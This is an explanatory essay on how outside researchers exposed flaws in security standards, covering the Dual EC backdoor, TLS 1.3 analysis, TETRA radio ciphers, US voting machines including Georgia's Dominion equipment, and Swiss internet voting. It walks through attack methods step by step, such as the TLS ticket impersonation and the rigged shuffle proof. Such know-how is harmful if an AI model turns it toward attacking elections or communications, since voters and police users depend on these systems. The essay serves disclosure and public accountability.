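Bernstein and colleagues recall that by the end of 2007 the public cryptographic community considered Dual EC dead. Cryptographers had persuaded one another of this without checking what engineers were installing. NIST's list of validated products later showed Dual EC in dozens of commercial libraries. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE.

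A validated product did not necessarily use the generator. The validated version of OpenSSL, a free encryption library, failed its self-test whenever anyone selected Dual EC, so probably nobody ever ran it there. No one has counted the engineers who read the warning in 2007 and chose a different generator, so the talk may have prevented more harm than is documented.

Where software did use Dual EC, attacks were practical. In 2014 Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and seven co-authors replaced the official points in several libraries with points whose secret number they knew, then attacked TLS connections. On a cluster of 16 processors, the attack took under three seconds for one version of BSAFE, about an hour for another, and one to three hours for Microsoft's library.

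NIST had made the back door more useful after publishing the standard. The 2006 version let software mix fresh input into the state between requests, which often defeated the attack. A revision in March 2007 added an extra update of the state. Its official purpose was to protect past outputs if somebody stole the current state, but it also made the attack possible again. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler and faster change would have protected past outputs better.

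The number d has never become public, so the case against the NSA is circumstantial, though Felten thought it highly likely that the agency had created a trapdoor. The 2013 leak supplied evidence of intent, which Shumow and Ferguson could not have obtained, but it added no mathematics to what they had said. Their talk let reporters connect vague secret memos to a particular algorithm, and it gave NIST something specific to remove.

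### What NIST changed after Dual EC

Felten found two times when NIST should have dropped Dual EC: when outsiders showed that its output was biased, and when they showed that whoever picked its elliptic curve points could hold a trapdoor. He thought NIST had acted in good faith but had deferred to the NSA both times. Kelsey also blamed an insular editing committee that ignored or played down outside comments, a committee member who championed Dual EC, and poor records.

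NIST (2015) described the resulting changes. It would publish the comments on its drafts, review each standard regularly, and hear appeals from people who believed it had broken its own procedures. It put an extra $6 million into cryptographic work and began revising its agreement with the NSA. Kelsey added that documents would list every co-author by name, because the NSA's part in the Dual EC standard had appeared only in the acknowledgements. NIST would consider algorithms from the NSA for a standard only after public analysis.

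Kelsey doubted that the new procedures alone would prevent another Dual EC. He put more trust in a change of culture at NIST, greater distance from the NSA and more cryptographers on the staff. That seems right, since requiring an agency to answer critics is of limited use if nobody there can judge the criticism.

### TLS 1.3: analysis before deployment

When a browser opens a secure web page, it exchanges a few messages with the server, called a handshake, to agree on keys and prove the server's identity. The rules for this exchange are called Transport Layer Security (TLS). A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes these rules, and anyone can join the group's mailing list.

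A TLS handshake usually reveals only 28 consecutive bytes of random output. This leaves a Dual EC attacker with more bits to guess, so the attack takes about 2^31 steps instead of 2^15. Between 2006 and 2010, various people, including an NSA employee, proposed four changes that would have exposed more random output. The IETF standardised none of them, although BSAFE offered one as an option.

Paterson and van der Merwe (2016), in *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS*, describe the standardisation of TLS as reactive up to version 1.2, which came out in 2008. The TLS working group published a version, researchers attacked it, and the group patched it or wrote another. For TLS 1.3, the group wanted researchers to analyse the design before it published the standard. Van der Merwe's thesis, *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*, attributes the new version to increasingly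 practical attacks and to pressure for faster connections.

Academics analysed the drafts in two main ways. In a pen-and-paper proof, they try to show that anyone who could break the handshake could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. *A Cryptographic Analysis of the TLS 1.3 Handshake Protocol* contains proofs of this sort. In a symbolic analysis, they assume the encryption is unbreakable and look for errors in the order and content of the messages. They give a computer program the protocol's rules, its security goals and an attacker who can read, alter, block and replay everything on the network. The program searches for any sequence of messages, across any number of connections, that violates a goal.

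Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, used the program Tamarin to analyse the tenth draft. The draft met its main goals of keeping the keys secret and letting each side verify the other's identity. When they added delayed client authentication, a feature the working group wanted, they found an attack. This feature lets a server ask users to prove who they are after a connection is open, for example when someone clicks on a restricted page.

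Call the user Alice, the honest server Bob, and the attacker Charlie. Charlie runs a server that Alice visits.

1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie separately connects to Bob. Servers can give a visitor a ticket, a label for a shared secret that makes the next connection quicker. Charlie gets a ticket from Bob and gives Alice one with the same label. The secrets behind the two tickets are different, and Charlie knows both.
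2. Alice uses her ticket to reconnect to Charlie. Charlie reconnects to Bob and copies the random values across in both directions, so the opening messages of the two connections match.
3. Charlie asks Bob for a restricted page. Bob asks for a signature as proof of identity, and Charlie passes the request to Alice.
4. Alice signs a hash of the opening messages on her connection. Charlie's connection to Bob has the same hash, so Charlie forwards her signature and Bob accepts Charlie as Alice.

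The attack worked because nothing in the signed messages tied the signature to one connection. A full handshake includes the server's certificate, which would have identified Charlie, but a reconnection with a ticket leaves it out.

Cremers and colleagues reported the attack to the working group. In the eleventh draft, the client's signature also covered the server's "Finished" message, a check value computed with that connection's secret. Charlie's two connections have different secrets and therefore different check values, so Bob would reject Alice's signature. By February 2016, according to their workshop slides, Cremers and colleagues were about halfway through proving the new draft secure. The timing of the change and how closely it addressed the flaw are good evidence that outside analysis improved the design.

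The working group had an easier decision than NIST. Its critics could show every message of a working attack, the repair was small, and the feature was not yet in a finished standard that products had to follow. The group also had members who understood the criticism, and no supplier was pressing it to keep the flawed version. Dual EC's critics had also spoken up before publication, so early criticism alone does not explain the difference.

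Academics kept analysing the drafts as they changed. In 2017 Cremers and colleagues modelled every kind of handshake in the 21st draft and called the collaboration between academics and the working group unprecedented. They found that after delayed authentication a client might not know whether the server had accepted its identity, so the two sides could disagree about who was logged in. The final standard leaves applications to resolve this.

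### What the proofs missed

The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. The following year, Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron described an attack they called Selfie. It applies when two machines authenticate each other with a secret key shared in advance instead of certificates, and each machine can both start and receive connections. An attacker can intercept the messages Alice's machine sends to Bob's and send them back to hers. Her machine then answers its own messages, and because the replies use the shared key, it accepts the connection as one to Bob's machine.

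The existing proofs were mathematically correct, but they assumed that the two holders of a key never swapped roles, which the standard did not enforce. The attack does not affect ordinary web browsing, where servers use certificates. In 2022 the IETF published guidance that states the assumption explicitly. This case shows why outsiders need to check a proof's assumptions as closely as its steps, and compare them with how people use the product.

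The working group has since made formal analysis part of its routine. A panel of specialists, the Formal Analysis Triage Team (FATT), advises it on proposed changes. According to the IETF TLS Working Group's *TLS FATT*, the panel may say that a change needs no analysis, that an existing pen-and-paper proof needs updating, or that somebody should build a model with a particular tool. The group can accept, amend or reject this advice. The panel deliberates in private and, according to the group's slides, assigns one member to each draft as a contact.

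Some of the people who do the analysis criticise the arrangement. In *Extensions to TLS FATT Process*, an individual proposal without the group's endorsement, Sardar (2026) objects that a draft's authors can consult the panel but other members, including those checking the draft, cannot. One draft seemed close to its final call for comments before the panel had announced a contact. Analysis can still stop a weak proposal. After researchers found vulnerabilities in a draft that would let a machine prove what software it runs, a separate working group took up the problem.

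A larger dispute concerns NIST's post-quantum standard ML-KEM. One draft would let TLS use it without the older elliptic-curve method. Sardar counted about 25 members who opposed the draft in its most recent final call. A connection that combines both methods stays secure if one of them fails, a protection that ML-KEM alone lacks. Supporters of the draft cite lower overhead, but Sardar says they have produced no study of it. Sardar asked the chairs for a panel review and complained that the editors had adopted almost none of the feedback. In June 2026, Sardar and other members were discussing an analysis of the two options on the mailing list. Formal analysis can show what each option relies on, but the group still has to decide how much extra overhead the second method is worth.

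### TETRA: secret ciphers in police radios

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) standardised TETRA, a digital radio system, in 1995. Most police forces that use digital radio rely on TETRA or one of a few competing systems, and some industrial operators also use TETRA. ETSI published most of the standard but released the ciphers only under non-disclosure agreements, so independent cryptographers could not examine them.

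*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) was the first detailed public analysis of the TETRA radio ciphers. The researchers, from the Dutch security firm Midnight Blue, extracted the ciphers from a radio by exploiting flaws in its software. One cipher, TEA1, accepted an 80-bit key but reduced it to 32 bits before using it. This cut the number of possible keys from 1.2 × 10^24 to about 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. The researchers found no such weakness in TEA2, the cipher reserved for European police, military and emergency services.

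Another flaw affected all the ciphers. A TETRA radio scrambles a message with a stream of bits computed from the key and the network's time, and it accepts the time from the base station without checking who sent it. An attacker posing as a base station can set a radio's clock back, make it produce an old stream again, and use that stream to decrypt a recorded message.

Meijer and colleagues said at a talk in August 2023 that they had kept quiet for two and a half years so that users could prepare. ETSI initially resisted the findings, rejecting the description of TEA1 as a back door. It said that export controls had dictated the strength of the encryption, though the reason for the weakness made little difference to a police force relying on the radio.

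In October 2023 ETSI's technical committee agreed unanimously to publish all the ciphers that protect TETRA's radio link. ETSI (2023) said the discussion followed the researchers' disclosure, which is strong evidence that the researchers influenced the decision. Zero Day's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms* reported that the release would cover seven ciphers, TEA1 to TEA7, and the key management specifications. ETSI said secrecy was common practice in the early 1990s and that governments now relied on public ciphers such as AES.

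Midnight Blue had already posted its own implementation of the older ciphers, so ETSI gave up little secrecy by opening them. Opening the three new ciphers, TEA5 to TEA7, was the more important concession. The evidence that the researchers prompted the creation of the new ciphers is weaker. ETSI (2022) announced them in October 2022, before the public disclosure, and gave quantum computers and other future attacks as the reason. The researchers had been warning people privately by then, but the announcement alone is not enough to tell whether those warnings sped up the work.

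Publishing the ciphers did not repair radios already in service. Some users could add end-to-end encryption, which protects a message all the way from one radio to another, and experts had recommended it for the most sensitive users. In 2025 the Midnight Blue team examined this layer. Conference Intel's *2 Cops 2 Broadcasting* (2025), a summary of the team's talk, reports that attackers could insert false voice traffic into encrypted calls and replay old text messages. One product shortened a 128-bit AES key to 56 bits, the length of a DES key. The team also found that a fix for the clock attack did not work. ETSI had decided to publish the ciphers for the radio link but not the design of the end-to-end layer, so the researchers again had to extract a secret design from a radio before they could test it.

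## Voting machines examined without the maker's consent

Most American voting-machine makers have kept their designs secret, as TETRA's designers did with its ciphers until researchers extracted them from a radio. The makers have treated the source code as a trade secret and often forbidden customers to let anyone inspect the machines. Swiss law later forced the owner of an internet voting system to publish its code, but American researchers had no such law. They worked from a leak, from second-hand machines, under court orders, or for state officials who could demand access.

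Those officials had this power because a voting machine needs approval, called certification, before counties can use it. A laboratory usually tests the machine against federal guidelines, and the state then decides whether to allow it. The state can generally also withdraw certification or attach conditions to it.

### The Diebold code

In January 2003 the campaigner Bev Harris found internal files that Diebold Election Systems, a leading maker, had left on an open server. They included source code for the AccuVote-TS, a touchscreen machine that stored votes electronically and gave voters no paper record to check. Four computer scientists from Johns Hopkins and Rice universities, who had no machine to test, read about 50,000 lines of the code. They reported in July 2003 that it fell far short of ordinary security standards, and published the final version of their report as *Analysis of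 an Electronic Voting System* (Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues, 2004).

Each voter received a smartcard that unlocked the machine for one ballot, after which the machine cancelled the card. But the machine did not use cryptography to check that the card was genuine. Someone could program a blank card to send the expected responses and ignore the cancellation, then vote repeatedly. Anyone with a forged administrator's card could end the voting early.

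The machine encrypted its stored votes with DES, but the programmers had written the same key into the code of every machine, so anyone who learned it could read the votes on any of them. Only a checksum protected the records against tampering, and an attacker could recalculate it after altering a vote. In 1997, Douglas Jones, who examined voting machines for the state of Iowa, had warned the system's earlier owners about the fixed key.

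The software also failed to hide the order in which people voted. It gave each ballot a serial number from a simple formula, so that sorting by number would shuffle the ballots. If the formula multiplied the last number by 5, added 3 and kept the remainder after division by 16, the first five ballots, starting from 7, would be numbered 7, 6, 1, 8 and 11. Sorting would put them out of order, but anyone who knew the formula could see that 7 leads to 6 and 6 leads to 1, and restore the original order. An observer who had noted who voted when could then match people to votes.

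Diebold replied that the code was out of date and that the researchers had ignored the poll workers, locks and checks that protect a real election. The first objection was weak, since a company spokesman later confirmed that several states had used the code in November 2002. The second was stronger, because the researchers had examined only the software. Diebold's supporters also pointed out that one of the four researchers, Aviel Rubin, had advised a voting-technology company and held stock options in it. Rubin resigned and gave up the options. Anyone with the code could still check the flaws.

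Maryland had just agreed to spend more than $55 million on Diebold machines, so its governor commissioned a review from the contractor SAIC. In September 2003 SAIC reported that the system was at high risk of compromise, but thought better procedures could reduce many of the risks. The state published a heavily redacted version of the report and went ahead with the purchase. In January 2004 a second team, hired by the legislature's staff, attacked the machines in a mock election, picking their locks in seconds and defeating the smartcards. Reviews that Ohio commissioned of four makers' systems found 57 potential security risks, which suggested that the problem went beyond Diebold.

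Feldman, Halderman and Felten (2006), researchers at Princeton, answered the objection that nobody had attacked a real machine. They obtained an AccuVote-TS from a private party and found that one minute with the machine or its memory card was enough to install vote-stealing software. They could also make the software spread from machine to machine. Diebold said that counties protected their machines with security tape and numbered seals. The researchers replied on the blog Freedom to Tinker that their paper had already explained why these measures would not stop the attacks.

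### California's Top-to-Bottom Review

Debra Bowen became California's secretary of state in January 2007 and promised to review every voting system in use. One of the orders that followed (California Secretary of State, 2007) cites section 19222 of the state's Elections Code, which required the secretary to review systems periodically for defects. She could withdraw approval from unacceptable systems, which gave her a practical way to demand source code and machines, because a maker that refused could lose its customers in the state.

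Election Systems & Software did not submit its ballot counter, used only in Los Angeles County, in time for the main review, so California Secretary of State Bowen withdrew approval of the system. The company then handed it over, a consulting firm arranged a separate examination, and Bowen conditionally approved the system in January 2008.

The state paid the University of California to run the main review, using researchers from outside the companies that made the machines. According to Government Technology's *California Unveils Details On Top to Bottom Review*, the university planned to have three teams of about seven people, from universities and private companies, examine the documents and source code and carry out penetration tests, known as "red team" attacks. The public reports left out some details that would have helped an attacker.

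The red teams defeated the security of all three makers' systems. Bishop (2007) states in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that the teams did not assume officials would follow any particular protective procedures.

The Diebold reviewers found that one person with brief access to a single machine could plant a virus that could spread on memory cards to the county's central computer and from there to other machines. The machines also still kept records that could reveal the order of the votes, four years after Kohno and colleagues described the problem.

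Hart InterCivic connected its machines in a polling place by cable, and the reviewers found that an attacker could tamper with them through an exposed connection. All its machines in a county shared one secret key. The red team replaced the built-in software on Sequoia's touchscreens with a version that could behave correctly during tests and change votes in an election. The reviewers also found that Sequoia's encryption was easy to get around.

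Makers and some election officials called the attacks unrealistic because the testers had source code and unrestricted access. This was a fair objection to estimates of how likely an attack was, but it did not excuse the flaws. Matt Blaze, who led the examination of Sequoia's code, replied that the red teams had succeeded because the built-in protections "simply don't work properly" (quoted in Schneier, *More on the California Voting Machine Review*).

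According to Government Technology, withdrawing a system's approval could affect only elections at least six months away, and California's presidential primary was on 5 February 2008. Bowen announced her decision at 11:45 pm on 3 August 2007, fifteen minutes before the deadline. She withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately restored it with conditions. Each polling place could use only one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen, mainly for voters with disabilities, and officials had to count the paper records of those votes by hand. Hart's system could remain in wider use, with new security measures.

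The timing and the close match between the findings and the conditions are strong evidence that the review caused the restrictions. Bowen's election was also necessary, since an official who did not want a review would probably not have ordered one on this scale. A lawsuit against the Diebold machines was also already under way, and in Scoop's *Group Declares Victory In Electronic Voting Case*, the campaigners announced that Bowen's decision had given them what they wanted.

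Georgia used the same Diebold models statewide until the end of 2019 and, according to Halderman, who worked on California's review, never patched the flaws. Georgia's officials could read the same public reports as Bowen, so the findings alone were not enough to get the machines restricted.

### Nedap and the return to paper

Dutch critics brought about a more complete withdrawal of voting machines. By 2006, machines made by Nedap recorded about 90 per cent of votes in the Netherlands and produced no paper record. A campaign group obtained some of the machines and showed on national television that someone could replace their memory chips in about five minutes and alter the results. The group also picked up radio signals that could reveal a vote from several metres away.

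The Dutch government first withdrew approval from another maker's machines, whose radio signals carried further than Nedap's. In September 2007, after an official commission criticised how the state had approved and supervised voting machines, the government announced that it would also withdraw the rules under which Nedap's machines were certified. In May 2008 it decided to keep voting on paper. Using paper was easier than replacing one computer system with another, because officials already knew how to count paper ballots and needed no new supplier. The campaigners had also demonstrated the attack to a national audience, which made it hard for officials to leave the problem to specialists.

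### Legal risk and the copyright exemption

An American researcher who obtained a voting machine lawfully could still face a lawsuit for examining it. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to bypass the technical locks on copyrighted software, even if they don't intend to copy it. Some of the files on Diebold's server were encrypted archives, which Kohno and colleagues left alone. The Register's *Fraud potential found in e-voting systems* (2003) describes their material as unencrypted source code.

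Makers also used copyright and contract law against critics. In 2003 Diebold sent copyright notices to get its leaked internal emails taken off the internet. Two students and an internet provider sued, and a federal court found in 2004 that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights. The company paid $125,000 in damages and costs. In 2008 a New Jersey county asked Edward Felten and his Princeton colleague Andrew Appel to examine the state's Sequoia machines. Sequoia warned them that it would act against any breach of its licences, and the county dropped the plan. Appel gained access later that year through a court order.

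In October 2015 the Librarian of Congress, who can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on bypassing digital locks, allowed good-faith security research on several kinds of device. The exemption took effect immediately for voting machines and a year later for the other devices. The researcher had to acquire the machine lawfully and avoid harming the public, and could not test it during an election. Later rules, renewed every three years, widened the exemption. It does not protect anyone who breaks into a computer, steals a machine or violates a contract, so it helps most when researchers can buy equipment second-hand.

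In July 2017 the organisers of DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, bought old voting machines and invited attacks from visitors, who broke into some within hours. Virginia's elections department then asked the state's technology agency to examine its paperless touchscreens. In September, two months before an election for governor, the state board decertified them. Virginia had already planned to retire the touchscreens by 2020, so the demonstrations and the state's own tests sped up a decision it had already made.

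### ImageCast X: the sealed report

In 2018 a federal judge, Amy Totenberg, warned Georgia about its Diebold voting machines in a lawsuit brought by voters and the Coalition for Good Governance, a campaign group. In April 2019 the state passed a law to replace the machines. Totenberg's order to stop using them after that year's elections came in August, too late to have prompted the law.

Georgia bought new equipment from Dominion Voting Systems for $107 million. Voters make their choices on a touchscreen called the ImageCast X, which prints them on paper as text and as a QR code. The scanner counts only the QR code, which voters cannot read.

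The plaintiffs challenged this system too. In September 2020 Totenberg let them test it, and they hired Halderman, by then at the University of Michigan, and Drew Springall of Auburn University. The two received a touchscreen and a scanner set up as for a Georgia election, and worked under video monitoring and a confidentiality order. In about 12 person-weeks they found flaws in almost every part of the touchscreen that an attacker could reach. The worst one allowed an attack on a whole county:

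1. Election workers prepare ballot data on a central county computer and carry it to each touchscreen on a USB stick. An attacker who has broken into that computer alters the ballot file.
2. When a touchscreen unpacks the file, a software flaw lets the file overwrite parts of the system and install the attacker's program with full control.
3. The program changes the QR code on some ballots, or changes both the code and the text.

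A careful hand count of the text could expose the first kind of change but not the second, which would make the text wrong as well, so only voters who checked their ballots could catch it. In a mock election with machines that secretly altered one vote on every printout, Halderman and his students found that only about 6 per cent of voters reported the error. Georgia's study of real voters in 2020 found that fewer than 20 per cent inspected their ballots for at least five seconds.

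Halderman and Springall filed their report under seal on 1 July 2021. Georgia's lawyers received it that day, but Dominion did not see it until December, when the court ordered the parties to share it. In February 2022 Totenberg allowed the researchers to give it to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, whose coordinated disclosure programme could alert other states. In June, CISA's *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (2022) confirmed nine flaws and urged officials to reduce the risks as soon as possible. CISA had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election.

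Dominion produced an update, and the federal Election Assistance Commission certified it in March 2023. Halderman wrote that he and Springall could not check whether it worked because they had no access to the new software. The public could not read their report until June 2023, nearly two years after they filed it. Sealing the report may have kept the details from attackers, but it delayed Dominion's repair and prevented other experts from judging the findings.

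Dominion's lawyers also hired MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to assess the report. In its *Independent Technical Review* (2022), MITRE judged the proposed attacks impractical in a real election, assuming that officials strictly controlled access to the equipment. The state's defenders similarly argued that the researchers had been given special access that an attacker would not have. Halderman objected that MITRE had tested neither the machines nor their software, and more than 25 security experts asked it to retract its review.

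Events in Georgia had already undermined MITRE's assumption that the voting software was under control. After the 2020 election, officials in Coffee County let allies of Donald Trump copy the software. Skoglund (2022), an expert witness for the plaintiffs, found that at least ten people had received copies between January and June 2021. MITRE could still reasonably say that altering an election takes more than a technical flaw.

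Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, nevertheless announced in 2023 that the state would not install the update until after the 2024 presidential election. Officials said updating tens of thousands of touchscreens and scanners sooner was impractical.

### Georgia's machines in late 2026

Totenberg dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown a legal injury that a federal court could remedy (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia, *Opinion and Order*, 2025). She did not decide whether the machines were secure. Raffensperger's office nonetheless called the ruling a "resounding vindication" of the state's elections (Georgia Secretary of State, 2025). Although the plaintiffs lost, Totenberg wrote that their work had prompted meaningful legislation.

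One such law, passed in 2024, banned the use of QR codes to count votes, effective July 2026. Raffensperger's office estimated that the change would cost $66 million and also offered a simpler software patch for $15 million. The legislature paid for neither (Groves, 2026, *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system*). Lawmakers met in a special session in June 2026, days before the deadline, and postponed the ban until 1 January 2028 (Groves, 2026, *Georgia lawmakers punt fight over voting machines to 2028*).

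A separate flaw then revived the argument over Dominion's update. In 2022 Halderman and other researchers had found that Dominion's scanners shuffled ballot records with a formula that outsiders could reverse, the same kind of mistake Kohno and colleagues had found in Diebold's code. The update was meant to fix this too. In August 2026 Max Springer, a Princeton researcher who does not specialise in security, used AI tools and public records to reconstruct the order of 1.5 million ballots from Georgia's May primary. He described this in the Center for Information Technology Policy's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026). Groves reported that Springer could tell with fair certainty how more than 2,200 people in two counties had voted.

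The flaw does not let anyone change votes. Raffensperger's office told counties to withhold some records and send requests for others to the state, which would black out the revealing details. Brumback (2026) reported in *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* that many other places with the same equipment had installed the update, while some had restricted their records instead. Marilyn Marks, who runs the Coalition for Good Governance, argued that Georgia should stop recording the identifying information because officials and contractors could still see it. Restricting the records also makes it harder for outsiders to check an election.

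In August the State Election Board rejected a proposal to force Secretary of State Raffensperger to install the update. Some members doubted they had the authority, and a state lawyer said Raffensperger had not certified the new software. On 1 October the board reversed itself in a split vote (WSB-TV, *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines*, 2026). It also ordered copies of the machines' hard drives for federal agencies. Raffensperger's office had already said an update before the November election was impossible, and Georgia's Supreme Court had ruled in 2025 that the board had exceeded its powers in other matters.

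Georgia kept counting QR codes in the November midterms. A committee must recommend a replacement system by late January 2027, and buying one would take another four to six months, according to *Georgia is shopping for a new voting system for 2028* (Groves, 2026). The law calls for standards based on hand-marked paper ballots but still defines the official vote as text printed by a voting machine. Lawmakers and campaigners disagree about whether the law commits the state to touchscreens.

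Georgia's next secretary of state must certify any voting system the state buys. *Georgia midterms will decide who OKs how people vote* (Groves, 2026) reported that the Republican candidate, Tim Fleming, preferred hand-marked ballots and the Democrat, Penny Brown Reynolds, preferred machines. Brown Reynolds won, and a week after the election, *What Georgia's incoming Secretary of State plans to do first* (Dukes, 2026) reported on her plans.

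### Paper records, certification and audits

Researchers' clearest national influence was on the adoption of paper records. In November 2003, four months after the Diebold analysis, California's secretary of state announced that touchscreens would need a paper record that voters could check. Other states followed, and by 2024 about 98 per cent of American votes had a paper record. Researchers supplied the main argument for this change, but its pace depended largely on funding. Congress had paid for many of the paperless machines under a 2002 law, passed after the disputed Florida count of 2000. Maryland's legislature voted in 2007 to move to paper, but the state did not do so until 2016, partly because of the cost. Russian interference in the 2016 election and new federal money in 2018 gave the remaining states more reason to switch.

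Certification has changed more slowly. Halderman reports that federally accredited laboratories had tested the ImageCast X repeatedly, and that the Election Assistance Commission said none of the flaws he and Springall found broke its rules. The guidelines the commission adopted in 2021 require that an undetected software error cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. In its notice about the ImageCast X, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2022) said that testing under these guidelines would include penetration tests. Researchers had long asked for this, but older machines can stay in use under their old certificates.

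Certification can also slow repairs. Dominion's update spent about five months in federal testing, and Georgia then cited the lack of state certification as a reason not to install it. Halderman proposes withdrawing the certificate of a vulnerable version once a fix is available, which would give the state a reason not to delay. Counties would need enough notice and money to install the fix before an election.

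Researchers also changed how officials check results. In 2007 the statistician Philip Stark served on a panel that Bowen set up to study election audits, and he soon developed the risk-limiting audit. Officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the reported result, and keep sampling until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have counted every ballot. Colorado introduced these audits statewide in 2017. The audits can detect a scanner's miscount, but they cannot show whether a touchscreen printed what the voter chose.

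Georgia's QR-code ban had both technical and political causes. Halderman had shown why voters should not have to trust a code they cannot read, and the court credited the plaintiffs' work. Many Republican lawmakers were also responding to voters who believed Trump's false claims about the 2020 election. The legislature passed the ban but did not fund it. Many of Dominion's customers elsewhere, who had the same research and the same update, installed it. Georgia had to update equipment across 159 counties, and the official who had to approve the repair had also certified the original system and spent years defending it.

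## Swiss internet voting and the law that required published code

Swiss law gave everyone the right to read the code behind internet voting, a right that American researchers lacked for voting machines. The Federal Chancellery, which coordinates the government's work, sets the technical rules in an ordinance and authorises each use of internet voting in a federal vote. In *How not to prove your election outcome*, Haines, Lewis and colleagues quote the ordinance's requirement that source code be "easily obtainable, free of charge, on the internet". Anyone could examine, change and run the code for "ideational purposes" (roughly, non-commercial ones) and publish the results.

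The rule applied to systems meant for a large share of voters. A supplier that wanted to sell such a system had to publish its code, and the office that required this could also keep a faulty system out of an election.

### The 2019 test and its conditions

Swiss Post, the national postal service, ran a voting system built by the Barcelona company Scytl. Four cantons had used version 1.0 since 2016, which was certified for up to half of their voters. In 2018 Swiss Post proposed version 2.1 for all voters, which meant it had to meet stricter requirements and publish the code.

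Swiss Post also invited hackers to attack the new version between 25 February and 24 March 2019. In *Backdoor discovered in Swiss voting system*, Stone reported rewards of up to 50,000 Swiss francs. More than 3,000 people took part, according to the security company PortSwigger. They sent in 173 reports. Swiss Post confirmed 16 and put them all in its least serious category.

Researchers had to accept a non-disclosure agreement to get the code officially. It barred them from publishing a flaw until 45 days after their last exchange with the owners about it, so each new message could restart the waiting period. The code was therefore not a published design, regardless of the ordinance's purpose.

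Sarah Jamie Lewis of Open Privacy, a Canadian non-profit, refused to sign. She told PortSwigger that signing would be unethical, because the public had a right to know about critical problems in its voting systems. She worked with Vanessa Teague of the University of Melbourne and Olivier Pereira of the Catholic University of Louvain (UCLouvain) on a copy circulating online. People with official access confirmed it was genuine.

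The three researchers contacted the Chancellery and Swiss Post before publishing, and together they settled on 12 March as the date for everyone to go public. A researcher who had signed the agreement and last written to Swiss Post that day would have had to stay silent until 26 April. New South Wales, in Australia, was using related Scytl software in an election that ended on 23 March.

### Checking a vote without seeing it

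Before an election, each voter received by post a paper sheet with a secret code for every possible answer. After the voter made a choice online, the website displayed the code for the answer it had received. If malicious software on the voter's computer had changed the vote, the displayed code should not have matched the one printed beside the voter's choice.

A second set of checks covered the count. Four servers shuffled the encrypted votes in turn, so that nobody could link a decrypted vote to a voter. Each server put the votes in a new order and re-encrypted them, which changed how they looked but not what they contained. A dishonest server could replace votes during this step, so each server had to supply a zero-knowledge proof, which let auditors confirm that the outgoing votes matched the incoming ones without learning the new order.

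The proof depends on commitments. A commitment is like a sealed envelope: it hides a number, and the person who sealed it should be unable to change the number later. To commit to a number m, the server picks a random number r and publishes

c = g^m × h^r

where g and h are public constants. To open the commitment, it reveals m and r, and anyone can recompute c.

In a small example, g = 2 and h = 8, and every result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. The server commits to m = 4 with r = 5. Both 2^4 and 8^5 leave a remainder of 16, so c is the remainder of 16 × 16 = 256, which is 3.

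But 8 is 2^3, so c is 2 raised to the power m + 3r, which is 4 + 15 = 19. Choosing m = 7 and r = 4 also gives 7 + 12 = 19. To check, 2^7 leaves a remainder of 13 and 8^4 leaves 2, and 13 × 2 = 26 leaves 3. The server can therefore open the same commitment as a 4 or as a 7. It can keep raising m by 3 as long as it lowers r by 1 each time.

The trick requires a number x for which h = g^x, which is 3 in this example. With constants as large as Scytl's, outsiders cannot compute x, which is a discrete logarithm. But every server running Scytl's code had x, because it generated its constants by picking random exponents and raising g to them. A dishonest server could keep the exponents instead of erasing them, and no auditor could tell whether it had. The unexplained point Q in Dual EC posed the same problem.

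### How a server could change the result

Suppose four encrypted votes reach a dishonest server. The first two are for Anna, the third is for Beat and the fourth is for Carla. The server replaces the second vote with a re-encrypted copy of the third. In this simplified example, the votes stay in their original order.

1. The server commits to the order in which it claims to have put the votes.
2. It gets a challenge, a number it could not have predicted. Suppose this is 2. The powers of 2 then give the four incoming votes weights of 2, 4, 8 and 16.
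3. It commits to the weights that the outgoing votes should carry. Since it claims to have kept the order, these are also 2, 4, 8 and 16.
4. It proves that the second commitment contains the right weights in the promised order. This is true, so the proof passes.
5. It must now prove that the weighted votes come to the same totals before and after the shuffle, which the encryption allows it to do without revealing any single vote. Going in, Anna has 2 + 4 = 6, Beat has 8 and Carla has 16. Coming out, Anna has 2, Beat has 4 + 8 = 12 and Carla has 16. An honest calculation would expose the swap.
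6. The server therefore treats the commitment from step 3 as if it contained 6, 0, 8 and 16. Anna now has 6, Beat has 0 + 8 = 8 and Carla has 16, and the proof passes.

Nobody sees the switch because the proof hides the contents of the commitments. Beat wins, although Anna should have won with two votes.

In this version of the attack, the server also needs the random numbers that voters' devices used to encrypt the votes it manipulates. Malware on the devices could leak them, and so could a poor random number generator. The server doesn't need any information about Carla's vote, which it shuffles honestly. An attack that relies on compromised devices still violates the system's own requirements, under which votes were supposed to be safe from alteration even if an attacker controlled the voters' devices.

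Haines and colleagues also described a version of the attack that needs no leaked numbers. The last server in the chain finishes the decryption, so it can read the votes before it shuffles them. If someone has rigged the numbers that stand for the answers on the ballot, the server can turn a yes into a no by multiplying the encrypted vote by a suitable factor. The researchers published full-length rigged numbers that satisfied all the specified rules.

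### Decryption and return codes

After shuffling, each server partly decrypted the votes and had to prove it had done so correctly. With no live auditor to issue challenges, the server computed each challenge by hashing the details of what it was proving. This is safe only if the hash covers every detail. Scytl's hash left out part of the encrypted vote, so a dishonest server could compute the challenge, complete a false proof and then choose the missing part to fit.

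The researchers' attack used this to turn a valid vote into a meaningless number. Whoever controlled a server could use it to spoil votes for candidates they opposed, although they would again need random numbers from voters' devices. The spoiled votes would have looked strange to anyone who investigated, but the count would still have passed under the audit rules.

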